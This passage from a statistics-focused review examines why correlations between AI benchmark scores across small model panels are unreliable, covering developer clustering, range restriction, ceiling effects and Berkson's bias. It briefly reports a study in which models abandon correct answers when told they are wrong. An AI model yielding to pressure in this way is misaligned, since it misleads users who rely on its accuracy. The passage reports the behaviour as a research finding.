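| Kimi 2.5 | 48.7 | 61.8 | 60.3 |
| MAI-UI 8B | 48.7 | 45.9 | 37.9 |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 47.9 | 52.0 | 20.2 |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7 | 28.5 | 66.7 |

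Across the study's eight phone agents, success at ordinary tasks correlates at 0.91 with taking a relevant action and at 0.24 with choosing safely. One of the study's headings, "General Capability Does Not Predict Safe Choices", fairly describes these eight agents but goes too far as a claim about phone agents in general. The interval around 0.24 runs from −0.56 to +0.81, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderately strong negative relation to a strong positive one.

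The difference between the two correlations looks better supported at first. Williams's test, which is designed for correlations that come from the same agents and share a variable, gives a p-value of about 0.01 for the difference. The interval around 0.91 runs from 0.56 to 0.98 and overlaps with the other interval, but overlap is a poor test for correlations related in this way.

Capability has a correlation of 0.91 with relevant action but only 0.24 with safe choices, and nearly all of this difference depends on one agent, AutoGLM 9B. It is by far the weakest agent at ordinary tasks and does nothing useful at 71.5% of risky moments, but two-thirds of its relevant actions are safe. Without it, the correlations are 0.79 and 0.71. The results from seven agents are therefore no evidence that capability is related differently to the two measures.

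The study's main warning, that a harmless outcome may only reflect an inability to act, doesn't depend on the correlations. AutoGLM 9B took an unsafe action at only 9.5% of the risky moments, which would look like caution to anyone who didn't know how often it failed to act. The researchers also made the agents less able by removing the screenshots from their input on a subset of 200 cases, and this made the agents look safer. The average share of moments without a useful action rose from 35.3% to 77.0%, while the share with an unsafe action fell from 13.0% to 4.1%.

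The table also shows that equal capability doesn't guarantee equal safety. Kimi 2.5 and MAI-UI 8B both succeed at 48.7% of ordinary tasks. On the same 684 risky moments, Kimi chose the safe action 37.3% of the time and MAI-UI 17.4%. Over that many moments, a 20-point gap is far larger than chance would produce. This comparison involves only two agents, so its precision depends on the number of moments and would be the same if the other six agents hadn't been tested.

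*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) uses an even smaller panel of six models. Jittham asked each model to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, then told it that its answer was wrong. Jittham suspected a ceiling effect, in which a model that already calls nearly every review truthful has little room to become more agreeable. The correlation between how often a model initially said "truthful" and how often it gave up correct answers was −0.16 (p = 0.77).

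In an appendix, Jittham gives an interval of roughly −0.85 to +0.70 for this correlation, notes that detecting a correlation of 0.5 would take about 29 models, and calls the result inconclusive. The main text is less careful. There, Jittham treats the correlation as "suggestive support" for the ceiling effect, while acknowledging that GPT-4.1 drives most of it. Without GPT-4.1, the correlation over the other five models is +0.54. Jittham recommends at least 15 to 20 models for future work, but by the appendix's calculation, even 20 are too few to detect a correlation of 0.5 reliably.

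The abstract also states that more capable models show larger effects. The six models form three pairs, each with a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem before answering) and a non-reasoning model from the same company. OpenAI's o3 gave up correct answers in 18.0% of trials, compared with 13.0% for GPT-4.1. In the Anthropic and DeepSeek pairs, the reasoning model gave up correct answers less often than the non-reasoning model. Three pairs with mixed results can't support a general claim about capability.

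Jittham's evidence that pressure makes answers worse is much stronger. Accuracy fell by 3.5 to 8.5 points in all six models. Each model was compared with itself on 200 reviews, so differences between models can't have caused the drop.

### A panel of fifteen

In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published automated tests of persuasiveness on the same fifteen models to see whether the tests rank models in the same order. They planned the number of models in advance. In one test, the model being tested tries to raise another model's support for a political claim. In another, it plays a con artist who asks for money.

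One study used fifteen models, partly because of published advice to use at least ten when comparing benchmarks. With fifteen, the standard error of a rank correlation near zero is about 1/√14 = 0.27. That is enough precision to tell strong agreement from little or none, as the study concluded, but not to reliably tell weak agreement from none.

Eight of the nine tests gave scores stable enough for the main analysis. Dementaviciute and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.25 between pairs of these tests, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.50 after allowing for the choice of models. A single correlation of 0.25 from fifteen models would have an interval from about −0.30 to 0.68. Averaging over the 28 pairs roughly halved the width. Averaging 28 independent correlations would have cut it to about a fifth, but all the pairs use the same fifteen models, so an unusual model affects many of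 them at once.

Low agreement can also come from noisy scores. To check this, the researchers split each test's items into halves and measured how well the two halves agreed, which gives the test's reliability. They then estimated what the correlation between two tests would be without noise:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

Correcting for random error in the scores raised the average correlation only from 0.25 to 0.29, so such error is a poor explanation for the weak agreement. The correction doesn't make the fifteen models any more representative, and the interval over models is still about as wide.

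Refusals explained part of the disagreement. In the main analysis, a refused attempt counts as zero persuasion. When the researchers excluded refusals and empty answers, average agreement rose by 0.09, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.14. More than half of the increase, 0.054, came from a single table entry, for a game in which Claude-Fable-5.1 had to trick another model into saying a secret word and refused every round. Most of the rest came from Claude-Fable-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B refusing to play the con artist. With a different panel of fifteen models, the effect could be much larger or close to zero. The interval doesn't reflect this because the researchers calculated it by resampling the test items while keeping the same models.

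The researchers also looked for features that would explain which tests agree. They tried eighteen ways of grouping the eight tests, such as honest persuasion against manipulation. The most promising groupings had p-values between 0.021 and 0.037. To correct for having tried eighteen groupings, the researchers shuffled the tests between groups many times and compared each result with the best result from the eighteen groupings in each shuffle. This raised the p-values to between 0.23 and 0.39, and the researchers called the patterns indicative only.

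The eight correlations between individual tests and general capability were not corrected for multiple comparisons. Six had p-values below 0.05, but only one, a correlation of 0.90, would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. Some of the other five are probably real, though, because chance alone would produce an average of only 0.4 p-values below 0.05 among eight correlations. The Bonferroni correction is strict because it guards against even one false positive, so a real correlation can still fail it.

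### Related models carry less information

All the intervals so far treat each model as independent evidence. Models from one developer often share training data and safety policies, and sometimes weights, so a second model from the same developer adds less information than one from a new developer. In *Libra-Leaderboard*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested 26 models from 14 organisations on safety tasks and found that models from the same organisation had more similar results than models from different ones. They suggested that safety may depend mainly on training data, though shared safety policies would produce the same pattern.

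Biologists face the same difficulty when they compare species, because close relatives resemble each other. *Phylogenetic effective sample size* (Bartoszek, 2018) describes ways to calculate how many unrelated species would carry as much information as the related ones in a dataset. In an earlier study it cites, 49 mammal species carried as much information as about six unrelated ones for estimating their common ancestor's trait value. Researchers who ignore such relationships get confidence intervals that are too narrow.

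The loss for a correlation between two metrics depends on how much developers differ on each metric. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of a metric's variance that lies between developers. An ICC of 0 means that models from the same developer are no more alike than models from different developers, and an ICC of 1 means that all models from the same developer have the same score.

The effect on r is easiest to work out for two metrics, x and y, that have no true relation. Rescale both to mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation is then roughly the average of the products xy over the n models. The variance of a sum is the total of the covariances between all its terms, counting each term with itself. Each product contributes 1 with itself. Two products from different developers contribute 0. Two products from the same developer contribute ICCx × ICCy, because the two models' x scores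 have a covariance of ICCx and their y scores a covariance of ICCy. If every developer has m models in the panel, each model has m − 1 siblings, and the variance of r grows by the factor

1 + (m − 1) × ICCx × ICCy

Dividing n by this factor gives the effective sample size. For example, a sample of 24 models might include four from each of six developers. If the models were unrelated, the minimum detectable correlation would be 0.55. If both ICCs are 0.5, the factor is 1 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.75, so the effective sample size is about 14 and the minimum detectable correlation rises to 0.69. If both ICCs are 0.8, the factor is 2.92, so the effective sample size is about 8 and the minimum detectable correlation rises to 0.85.

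If either ICC is zero, the factor is 1 and clustering does not reduce the effective sample size. In a series that runs from very small to very large models, capability may vary so much that its ICC is low, even if the models' safety scores are nearly identical. Counting only developers can therefore understate a panel's effective sample size.

There is also no single effective sample size for a panel. Bartoszek distinguishes the information about an average from the amount of independent signal in the data, which he measures by how much of each species' value the other species can't predict. For the same 24 models, the three calculations give different answers:

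| Quantity of interest | Effective size, ICC 0.5 | Effective size, ICC 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of one metric | 9.6 | 7.1 |
| Independent signal in one metric | 15.4 | 7.0 |
| Correlation between two unrelated metrics | 13.7 | 8.2 |

In Wang and colleagues' table of 18 models from eight developers, a standard analysis of variance gives an ICC of about 0.74 for R-Judge specificity, 0.68 for InjecAgent robustness, 0.40 for AgentHarm safety and 0.39 for GPQA. The developers have between one and six models each, so m − 1 becomes the average number of other models from the same developer, 2.4. For a correlation between R-Judge and InjecAgent, the 18 models then provide about as much information as 8 unrelated ones. For AgentHarm and GPQA, the figure is about 13. These estimates are rough because four of the eight developers have only one model in the table.

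### Resampling whole developers

The bootstrap is a more flexible method. In its ordinary form, the researcher draws n models from the panel with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all, and computes the correlation. The researcher repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Drawing models one at a time treats them as unrelated. To account for similarities among models from the same developer, the researcher draws whole developers with replacement, keeping each developer's models together. This version needs no estimate of the ICC, and it works when the true correlation isn't zero.

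Wang and colleagues used this method for their strongest relation, between AgentHarm and a separate test of jailbreak resistance. After adjusting for general knowledge, the correlation over 19 models was 0.72. Fisher's formula, which assumes the models are unrelated, gives an interval from about 0.38 to 0.89. Resampling developers widens it to 0.17 to 0.97. The relation still appears to be positive, but it could be anything from weak to almost perfect.

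Even this interval is only a guide, and Wang and colleagues caution that it is not a calibrated test. With eight developers, there are only 6,435 different draws, ignoring order. About a third of draws leave out any given developer, including OpenAI, which made six of the 18 models in their table, so the mix of models can vary greatly between draws. A bootstrap also can't include kinds of developer that the panel lacks, and with so few groups its intervals tend to be too narrow. Leaving out one developer at a time shows how fragile a result is. The correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety is 0.02 over all 18 models, but it ranges from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer is left out.

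Desai and colleagues resampled model families, and their 53 models came from 31 families. Resampling 31 families gives a much steadier interval than resampling eight, although two families from the same company may still resemble each other.

Another option is to keep one model per family. Mahbub and Biswas did this as a check, using ten image classifiers with different architectures, and found a correlation of 0.986 on one test set. A correlation that strong remains significant after 17 models are dropped, but a correlation of 0.5 usually would not.

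Some studies correlate properties of pairs of models, which can make a small sample look large. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models with one another, which gives 703 pairs. It measured how different two models' texts were by how little one text helped a compression program shorten the other. Pairs with more different texts tended to share fewer wrong answers, with an average correlation of −0.216 over ten benchmarks after adjusting for capability and similarity of meaning.

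The 703 pairs come from only 38 models. Each model appears in 37 pairs, so one odd model affects all 37, and the margin of error for each benchmark's correlation is larger than the roughly 0.07 it would be if the pairs were independent. Tieman and Markou therefore resampled the models and rebuilt the pairs each time. The estimated correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but its interval excluded zero on only four.

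Their interval for the average, −0.309 to −0.122, looks more decisive because they calculated it from the spread of the ten benchmark results. All ten results come from the same 38 models, so the interval shows how much the result varies between benchmarks but gives little indication of how it would change with a different set of models.

Even models from different developers may not be independent. Tieman and Markou cite earlier findings that models from competing laboratories choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Resampling by developer treats OpenAI's and Meta's models as independent, so the resulting interval is still too narrow when those models share sources of error.

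## How the spread of capability changes a correlation

Chance is only one reason two panels can give different correlations for the same pair of tests. Even with thousands of unrelated models, a correlation between capability and safety depends on how much the models differ in capability. If they are all about equally capable, capability can't explain much of the difference between their safety scores, even if it strongly affects safety among models in general.

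Psychologists know this problem from entrance exams, because a university can compare exam results with later grades only for the applicants it admitted, most of whom did well in the exam. Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, illustrated the effect with 5,000 simulated people whose test and performance scores correlated at 0.60. Among the half with the higher test scores, the correlation was only 0.40, although the line predicting performance from test scores was the same.

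### The formula for range restriction

Suppose safety scores rise linearly with capability scores, with the same amount of scatter around the line at every level of capability. Let r be the correlation between the two scores in the target population, where both are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. Capability then accounts for r² of the variance in safety scores, and scatter accounts for the remaining 1 − r².

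Now take a panel in which capability has a standard deviation of u instead of 1. The scatter keeps its variance, but the part that comes from capability becomes r²u². A squared correlation is capability's share of the total variance, so the panel's correlation r′ is given by

r′² = r²u² / (1 − r² + r²u²)

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

For r = 0.7 and u = 0.5, this is 0.35 / √0.6325 = 0.44.

| Correlation in the target population | Panel with 0.3 times the spread | Panel with half the spread | Panel with twice the spread |
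|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.97 |

The right-hand column shows range inflation. A panel that runs from tiny models to frontier ones exaggerates a correlation just as a narrow panel shrinks it. Ren and colleagues' chat models had a very wide range of sizes. Suppose that a buyer cares about a group of models with half that panel's spread in capability. By the formula, MT-Bench's correlation with capability would be 0.54 in this group instead of 0.79, and Chatbot Arena's would be 0.37 instead of 0.62. Chatbot Arena would then count as having a low correlation under the 40% threshold, with no change in the test or in how it relates to capability. (The formula is for Pearson correlations, but it is a fair approximation for Spearman ones when the scores are roughly normal.)

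Selecting models by capability can easily restrict its range severely. Dunbar and Linn's figures for a normal distribution show that the top half has 0.60 times the full standard deviation and the top tenth has 0.41 times. In a study of only the most capable tenth of models, a correlation of 0.7 would fall to 0.37. The study would also need more models to detect the weaker correlation, but fewer would be available. Detecting a correlation of 0.7 with 80% power takes about 14 models, while detecting 0.44 takes about 38 and detecting 0.28 takes nearly 100.

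Ranks give no protection and can hide the problem, because they run from 1 to n however close the scores are.

Restricting the range of capability can even change which of two correlations is larger. Dunbar and Linn calculated an example for military selection tests, but the numbers hold for any three normally distributed scores. Suppose that two safety tests each correlate at 0.50 with capability and at 0.45 with each other. Among the top half of models by capability, each test's correlation with capability falls to 0.33 and the correlation between the tests falls to 0.35. Among the top tenth, these correlations are 0.23 and 0.31. A researcher who studied only frontier models would conclude that the safety tests agree better with each other than with capability, which looks like good discriminant validity, even though the opposite is true in the full population.

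### Noise in a narrow panel

A narrow range also makes the scores themselves less reliable. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that reflects real differences between models. If it is 0.90 and the total variance is 1, then 0.90 of the variance is real and 0.10 is noise. In a panel where the observed standard deviation is half as large, the total variance is 0.25. The test has as many items as before, so the noise is still 0.10, which leaves only 0.15 for real differences. The reliability is therefore 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.60. In general,

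reliability in the panel = 1 − (1 − reliability in the population) / u²

where u is the ratio of the observed spreads. Hunter, Schmidt and Le (2006), in *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings*, used this formula for an aptitude test with a reliability of 0.81 among job applicants. Among the people whom employers had hired, it was about 0.57.

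How much this noise lowers the correlation depends on how models were selected for the panel. If a researcher selects them by the same capability scores used in the correlation, the formula for r′ already accounts for the noise. But models usually enter a panel because they are strong, as many other tests and users have found, so the correlation falls further because errors in this one score don't affect which models are selected. With a population correlation of 0.7 and a capability score with a reliability of 0.90, selection that halves the observed spread of scores lowers the correlation to 0.32 instead of 0.44.

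*Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) introduces a knowledge benchmark with 899 questions, on which gaps below about 2 percentage points between two models are too small to separate from noise. The order of the top ten models still looked stable. Rankings from random halves of the questions had an average Kendall correlation of 0.89 with the full ranking. This somewhat overstates the agreement, since the full set contains each half, but it shows that there can be real gaps between leading models. It is hard to judge reliability from the number of top models without also knowing the size of the gaps between them.

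The noise in capability scores also differs between models. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates capability from many benchmarks, and its scores are least precise for older models. This is because laboratories and leaderboards run more tests on frontier models, although old tests no longer separate those models. Adding older models to a panel widens its range of capability but also adds some of the noisiest scores.

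### When nearly every model gets the same score

The range of scores is most restricted at a test's ceiling. Suppose that 18 of 20 models refuse every harmful prompt in a test and the other two refuse 95% of them. If those two are the least capable models in the panel, the Spearman correlation between capability and refusal is +0.52. If they are the most capable, it is −0.52. Either value would count as significant, even though the other 18 models are tied and the capability ranks of these two alone determine the correlation. If those two also refused every prompt, the correlation would be undefined, because its formula would divide zero by zero.

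Capability tests have ceilings and floors too. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe a model's expected score with an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steep the curve is. A small gain in capability raises the score most when the score is 50%, and only about a fifth as much when it is 95%. Ho and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o1 and o3, which would both probably get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. At the low end of the curve, GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics.

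A benchmark near its ceiling can also lack scores for the strongest models. Several frontier models score above 90% on MMLU, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that developers had reported no MMLU score for newer ones such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. (Saturation is only one possible reason for the missing scores.) A correlation with reported MMLU scores therefore tends to leave out the most capable models, and the strong models that remain have similar scores.

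Researchers can check for saturation before computing correlations. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) uses the standard deviation of scores among models released at about the same time, and treats a benchmark as useless for studying relations between tests once that deviation approaches zero. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) divides the spread of the top five models on an old benchmark by their spread on a newer one. Such measures rest on very few models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) computed a saturation index with the top three models and with the top five, and found that the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, although some moved into a neighbouring saturation category.

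### Machine-translation metrics with and without outliers

Machine translation researchers encountered these problems years before the current AI benchmarks. They use automatic metrics to score translations without paying human raters, and the organisers of the yearly Conference on Machine Translation evaluate each metric by its Pearson correlation with human ratings across competing systems. In 2019, they found that for seven of 18 language pairs, the correlations shrank as they narrowed the set to the best systems. With only the best four, some correlations were zero or negative. The metrics seemed able to separate good translations from bad ones but unable to distinguish among the good ones.

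Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, re-examined the data with the number of systems held constant, sorting the systems by human rating and computing the correlation over a sliding window of four or eight neighbours. The correlation fluctuated at every level of quality. For German to English, BLEU, a metric that counts word sequences shared with a human translation, had a correlation of 1 with human ratings over the systems ranked 2 to 5 and −1 over those ranked 1 to 4, although the two windows share three systems. Mathur and colleagues concluded that there was too little data to tell whether the metrics get worse as translations get better. Any small group of similar systems could give a low correlation.

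They also looked at systems that were far worse than the rest. For English to German, two of the 22 systems were outliers by their human ratings. The last column below gives the correlation that the range restriction formula predicts if removing the outliers cut the spread of human ratings to 0.36 of its original size. This value fits most of the metrics.

| Metric | All 22 systems | Without the two outliers | Formula with u = 0.36 |
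|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| TER | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| chrF | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 | 0.65 |

For the first five metrics, a single change in spread accounts for nearly the whole drop. They track human ratings among ordinary systems, and the outliers only made the agreement look closer. YiSi-2, which compares a translation with the original sentence and needs no human translation, had no relation to human ratings among the 20 systems that were not outliers. Its correlation of 0.92 came entirely from giving low scores to very bad output. The first column of numbers does not distinguish these two cases, but a plot of the scores would, and Mathur and colleagues recommend making one.

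Removing outliers can also raise a correlation. YiSi-2 gave a very high score to one poor English-to-Russian system, and removing that system raised the metric's correlation with human ratings from −0.77 to 0.13. Dropping the system hides a serious error in the metric, so it makes sense to report both correlations. Mathur and colleagues identified outliers by human rating alone because a system that is unusual only in combining a high rating with a low metric score may be evidence that the metric is wrong.

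### BenchBench

*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) reports what seems to be the first systematic test of how the choice of models affects agreement between language-model benchmarks. Developers of new benchmarks often cite high agreement with established ones as evidence of convergent validity, or low agreement as evidence of discriminant validity. Perlitz and colleagues collected results up to January 2024 for more than 50 benchmarks and more than 200 models, and computed agreement over many subsets of the models. They released their method and data as the software package BenchBench.

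Researchers first compared how closely benchmarks agreed over the top 5, 10 and 15 models with how closely they agreed over wider sets. Two benchmarks could agree closely over a wide range of models but hardly at all over the best few. The top three models were almost never in the same order on two benchmarks.

A top-five list is short and covers a narrow range of capability, so this comparison mixes two effects. To separate them, Perlitz and colleagues compared equal-sized subsets of models drawn either at random from the whole list or as neighbours in the ranking, such as the models ranked 3 to 7. The neighbours came from anywhere in the list, so they weren't especially strong or weak. Benchmarks agreed less on neighbours than on random models, and the gap grew as the subsets got smaller. This is the best direct evidence that the spread of capability in a panel matters for AI benchmarks.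 Perlitz and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show how much of the gap is due to noise in the scores and how much to real disagreement about similar models.

Perlitz and colleagues also split the models into tiers. The average Kendall correlation between benchmarks was just below 0.5 in the bottom tier, below 0.2 in the middle and about 0.3 at the top. The bottom tier also had by far the most widely spread scores, which fits the range restriction formula. The pattern in the middle and top tiers is less neat, and Perlitz and colleagues declined to draw strong conclusions from it, such as a rule that researchers should leave out old models.

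Small subsets of models also gave erratic correlations even when they were chosen at random, with a standard deviation of nearly 0.25 between subsets. The Kendall correlation between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the models, which means the two tests put between about 83% and more than 99% of model pairs in the same order.

Perlitz and colleagues make four recommendations. Researchers should compare a new benchmark with the combined results of several established ones, because agreement with any single benchmark depends heavily on which one they pick. They should use at least ten models, preferably more, drawn at random from the full range of sizes and types. They should report agreement at several levels of detail, such as over groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models and over the whole range. And they should judge whether a correlation is high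 by comparing it with those of other benchmarks, not with a fixed threshold. Together, the recommendations reduced the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10.

That is a large improvement in consistency, but a consistent correlation may still be the wrong one for a given purpose. Drawing models from the whole range of capability gives a steady correlation for that range, which may be much higher than the correlation among the five models a buyer is choosing between. The advice to report several levels of detail guards against this, but it is easy to skip because following it makes the result look less tidy. The minimum of ten models is also too few to reliably detect a true correlation much below 0.8.

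### Epoch AI's benchmark correlations

Epoch AI publishes a table of Spearman correlations between the benchmarks in its database. The median is 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (The write-up swaps the last two figures in one passage, and gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another.) Epoch AI treats this broad agreement as a reason for building the Epoch Capabilities Index.

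Every pair of benchmarks in the table shares at least five models. If a pair shared only five, a correlation of 0.73 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.43 to 0.98. Many pairs share more, and the median over all pairs is steadier than any single entry, but individual entries should be read with caution.

Epoch AI warns that the correlations rest on few models, that selection affects which models have scores, and that the range of release dates matters a great deal. It contrasts METR Time Horizons with Fiction.liveBench. METR Time Horizons measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete, and its results run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would put models that far apart in the same order, so METR Time Horizons will tend to correlate highly with other benchmarks that span many years. Fiction.liveBench, which tests understanding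 of long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, and other benchmarks may well rank some of those models differently. A lower correlation for Fiction.liveBench would therefore be weak evidence that it measures an unusual ability.

Release date and capability are hard to separate in any long panel. Across 757 models in *The Price of Intelligence*, they have a Spearman correlation of 0.88. Zhu found an average correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, with every pair positive, and adjusted for release date before asking whether the tests measure the same thing. The adjustment can matter a lot. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.79 with each other and at 0.80 with release date, their correlation after removing the linear effect of date is

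(0.79 − 0.80 × 0.80) / (1 − 0.80²) = 0.42

The two correlations measure different things, so neither is the "true" one. The 0.79 is the correlation across models from all periods, and the 0.42 measures how far models that score high for their time on one test also score high for their time on the other.

However, recent or leading models don't always have a narrow spread of capability. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* reports a Pearson correlation of 0.72 between a software engineering test and GPQA's science questions across 34 frontier models up to March 2026. Readers can infer little about the spread from the label "frontier", so a study should report the standard deviation or range of its scores.

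### Correcting for range restriction

If a researcher knows how much narrower the panel is than the target population, the formula can run backwards. Let r′ be the correlation in the panel and U the population's standard deviation divided by the panel's. The corrected correlation is then

r = r′U / √(1 − r′² + r′²U²)

In an example from *Estimating Operational Validity Under Incidental Range Restriction* (Brown, Oswald and Converse, 2017), a correlation of 0.30 in a group with half the population's spread becomes 0.53 when corrected for the full population. Personnel psychologists routinely make such corrections. The corrections assume a straight-line relation, equal scatter around the line, a known population spread and selection on only one variable. Each of these assumptions is doubtful for AI models.

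The relation between capability and a benchmark score is usually S-shaped. The curve is flat near a ceiling, so a panel of frontier models gives a small slope. The correction applies that slope to weaker models, for which the real slope is steeper, so the corrected correlation is too low. If the slope is steeper in the panel than elsewhere, the corrected correlation is too high. YiSi-2 is an extreme case of a nonlinear relation, since no correction could have recovered a correlation of 0.92 from one of −0.01.

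Scatter is also unlikely to be equal across levels of capability. Weak models may all look harmless because they can't carry out a harmful task, while strong models can differ widely depending on how their developers trained them. In a frontier panel, this scatter would make the corrected correlation too low. But scores near a ceiling have less scatter, which would make it too high. A researcher who has data only on frontier models can't tell which error is larger.

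Correcting a correlation to match a population's spread requires choosing the population. Dunbar and Linn give the example of 227 finance clerks training with the US Marine Corps, whose aptitude scores correlated at 0.20 with their course grades. The correlation was 0.65 when corrected to a national sample of young people, and 0.57 when the calculation left out roughly the bottom fifth of that sample. Psychologists can use a national sample as the target, but for AI models the target might be every model ever released, those now on sale or those due next year, and each of these groups has a different spread.

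Even for a fixed population, the ratio of spreads depends on the scale. On Ho and colleagues' curve with α = 1, three models one unit of capability apart might score 27%, 50% and 73%, and three stronger models, also one unit apart, might score 88%, 95% and 98%. The two groups have the same spread in capability, but the stronger group's spread in percentage points is less than a quarter of the weaker group's.

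Finally, the formula assumes that capability scores alone decide which models are in the panel, but price, openness and the developer's reputation, among other things, also play a part. Hunter and colleagues showed that the standard correction is then usually too small. In the example where the true correlation is 0.7 and the observed one is 0.32, the standard correction gives only 0.55. For an aptitude test used to predict performance in jobs of medium complexity, the standard correction gave 0.49, while their own method, which allows for indirect selection, gave 0.66. Their method needs an estimate of the test's reliability and assumes that selection affects performance only through the ability that the test measures. A similar assumption for AI models would fail if a developer held back unsafe models.

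Correcting a correlation for range restriction can make it less accurate when several of the correction's assumptions fail together. Gross and Fleischman (1983), in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, used six sets of test scores from 913 schoolchildren, none of which had both a linear relationship and equal scatter. They selected children by one test, by another or by both, then compared the corrected correlation with the actual correlation for all the children. Errors were reasonably small only when they kept 80% or 90% of the children. At 70%, some corrected values were off by as much as 37%. In five of the six sets, the corrected correlation was closer to the actual one than the uncorrected correlation was. In the sixth, where the slope was steeper and the scatter smaller at high scores, the correction overshot so far that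 the uncorrected correlation was nearly always more accurate.

Correction also magnifies sampling error. If Brown and colleagues' correlation of 0.30 came from 26 unrelated models, its 95% interval would run from −0.10 to 0.62. Correcting for a halved spread raises the estimate to 0.53 and widens the interval to −0.20 to 0.84, even if the ratio of spreads is known exactly. A corrected value is therefore most useful as a check on how much the range could matter, reported beside the raw correlation and calculated for several plausible populations. The correction does not work when a model's safety affects whether researchers can observe it, because the missing models then differ from the observed ones in more than their capability.

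## When both metrics affect which models are observed

Range restriction usually weakens a correlation without changing its sign. Selection can distort a correlation more, even changing its sign, when both properties being compared affect which cases a researcher sees. This distortion is called Berkson's bias, after Joseph Berkson, the physician and statistician who described it for hospital patients.

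### Berkson's hospital patients

In the 1940s, some doctors treated diabetes by removing the gallbladder, because gallbladder disease and diabetes seemed to go together. *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (Berkson, 1946) showed why hospital records were poor evidence for this link. Either disease can bring a person to hospital, so two unrelated diseases may appear correlated among patients.

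Berkson's own example compared diabetics with patients who had poor eyesight. Downey gives a simpler version in *Jumping to Conclusions*. In a population of one million, 1% have diabetes and 3% have an inflamed gallbladder, and neither disease makes the other more likely. Each disease gives a person a separate 5% chance of being in the hospital sample, so someone with both has a 9.75% chance. Someone with neither has a 1% chance.

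| Group | In the population | Chance of being in the sample | In the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both diseases | 300 | 9.75% | 29 |
| Diabetes only | 9,700 | 5% | 485 |
| Gallbladder disease only | 29,700 | 5% | 1,485 |
| Neither | 960,300 | 1% | 9,603 |

In the population, 3% of diabetics have gallbladder disease, the same rate as everyone else. In the hospital, the figures are 5.7% for diabetics and 13.4% for other patients, so diabetes seems to protect the gallbladder. This happens because patients without diabetes must be in the hospital for some other reason, and gallbladder disease is a common one.

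With other admission chances, the bias can go the other way. Statisticians often describe the relation between two conditions with an odds ratio: the odds of one condition among people who have the other, divided by the odds among people who don't. Unrelated conditions have an odds ratio of 1. Hospital admission multiplies the population's odds ratio by

(chance with both × chance with neither) / (chance with only the first × chance with only the second)

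In Downey's example, this factor is (0.0975 × 0.01) / (0.05 × 0.05) = 0.39. Each disease alone makes admission five times as likely. If the two together made it 25 times as likely, the factor would be 1 and the hospital data would show no false relation. They make it only 9.75 times as likely, so the diseases look negatively related there.

Catalog of Bias' *Admission rate bias* describes a real case of the opposite error. In interviews with random samples of the general population, respiratory disease and diseases of the bones and joints had an odds ratio of 1.06, meaning almost no relation. Among interviewees who had been in hospital in the previous six months, the odds ratio was 4.06. Having both diseases must therefore have raised the chance of admission by nearly four times as much as the product of their separate effects.

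Some comparisons of hospital patients avoid this problem. In 1954, Kraus argued in *The Use of Hospital Data* that critics had become too suspicious of such studies, which then supplied most of the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. Kraus reasoned that smoking doesn't by itself send anyone to hospital, so admission can't create a false link between smoking and cancer. But it can hide a real one. In one of Kraus's invented populations, 80% of lung cancer patients smoke, compared with 60% of everyone else. If researchers compare the cancer patients with patients whose diseases are also more common in smokers, the figures become 80.0% and 80.8%, and the link disappears.

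Hospital admission is an example of a collider, a variable that two other variables both affect. Studying only cases with certain values of a collider can create or distort a relation between those two variables. A confounder is a common cause of two variables. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that failing to adjust for a confounder can cause bias, as can adjusting for a collider. Restricting a sample to hospital patients has the same effect as adjusting for admission.

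### Release as a collider

Suppose a company trains 100 versions of a model. Half are capable and half are safe, and the two properties are unrelated, so there are 25 versions of each combination. The company scraps the 25 that are neither capable nor safe and releases the rest. Half of the 50 capable models it releases are safe, compared with all 25 of the less capable ones. The correlation between capability and safety was zero across all 100 versions, but it is −0.5 among the released models.

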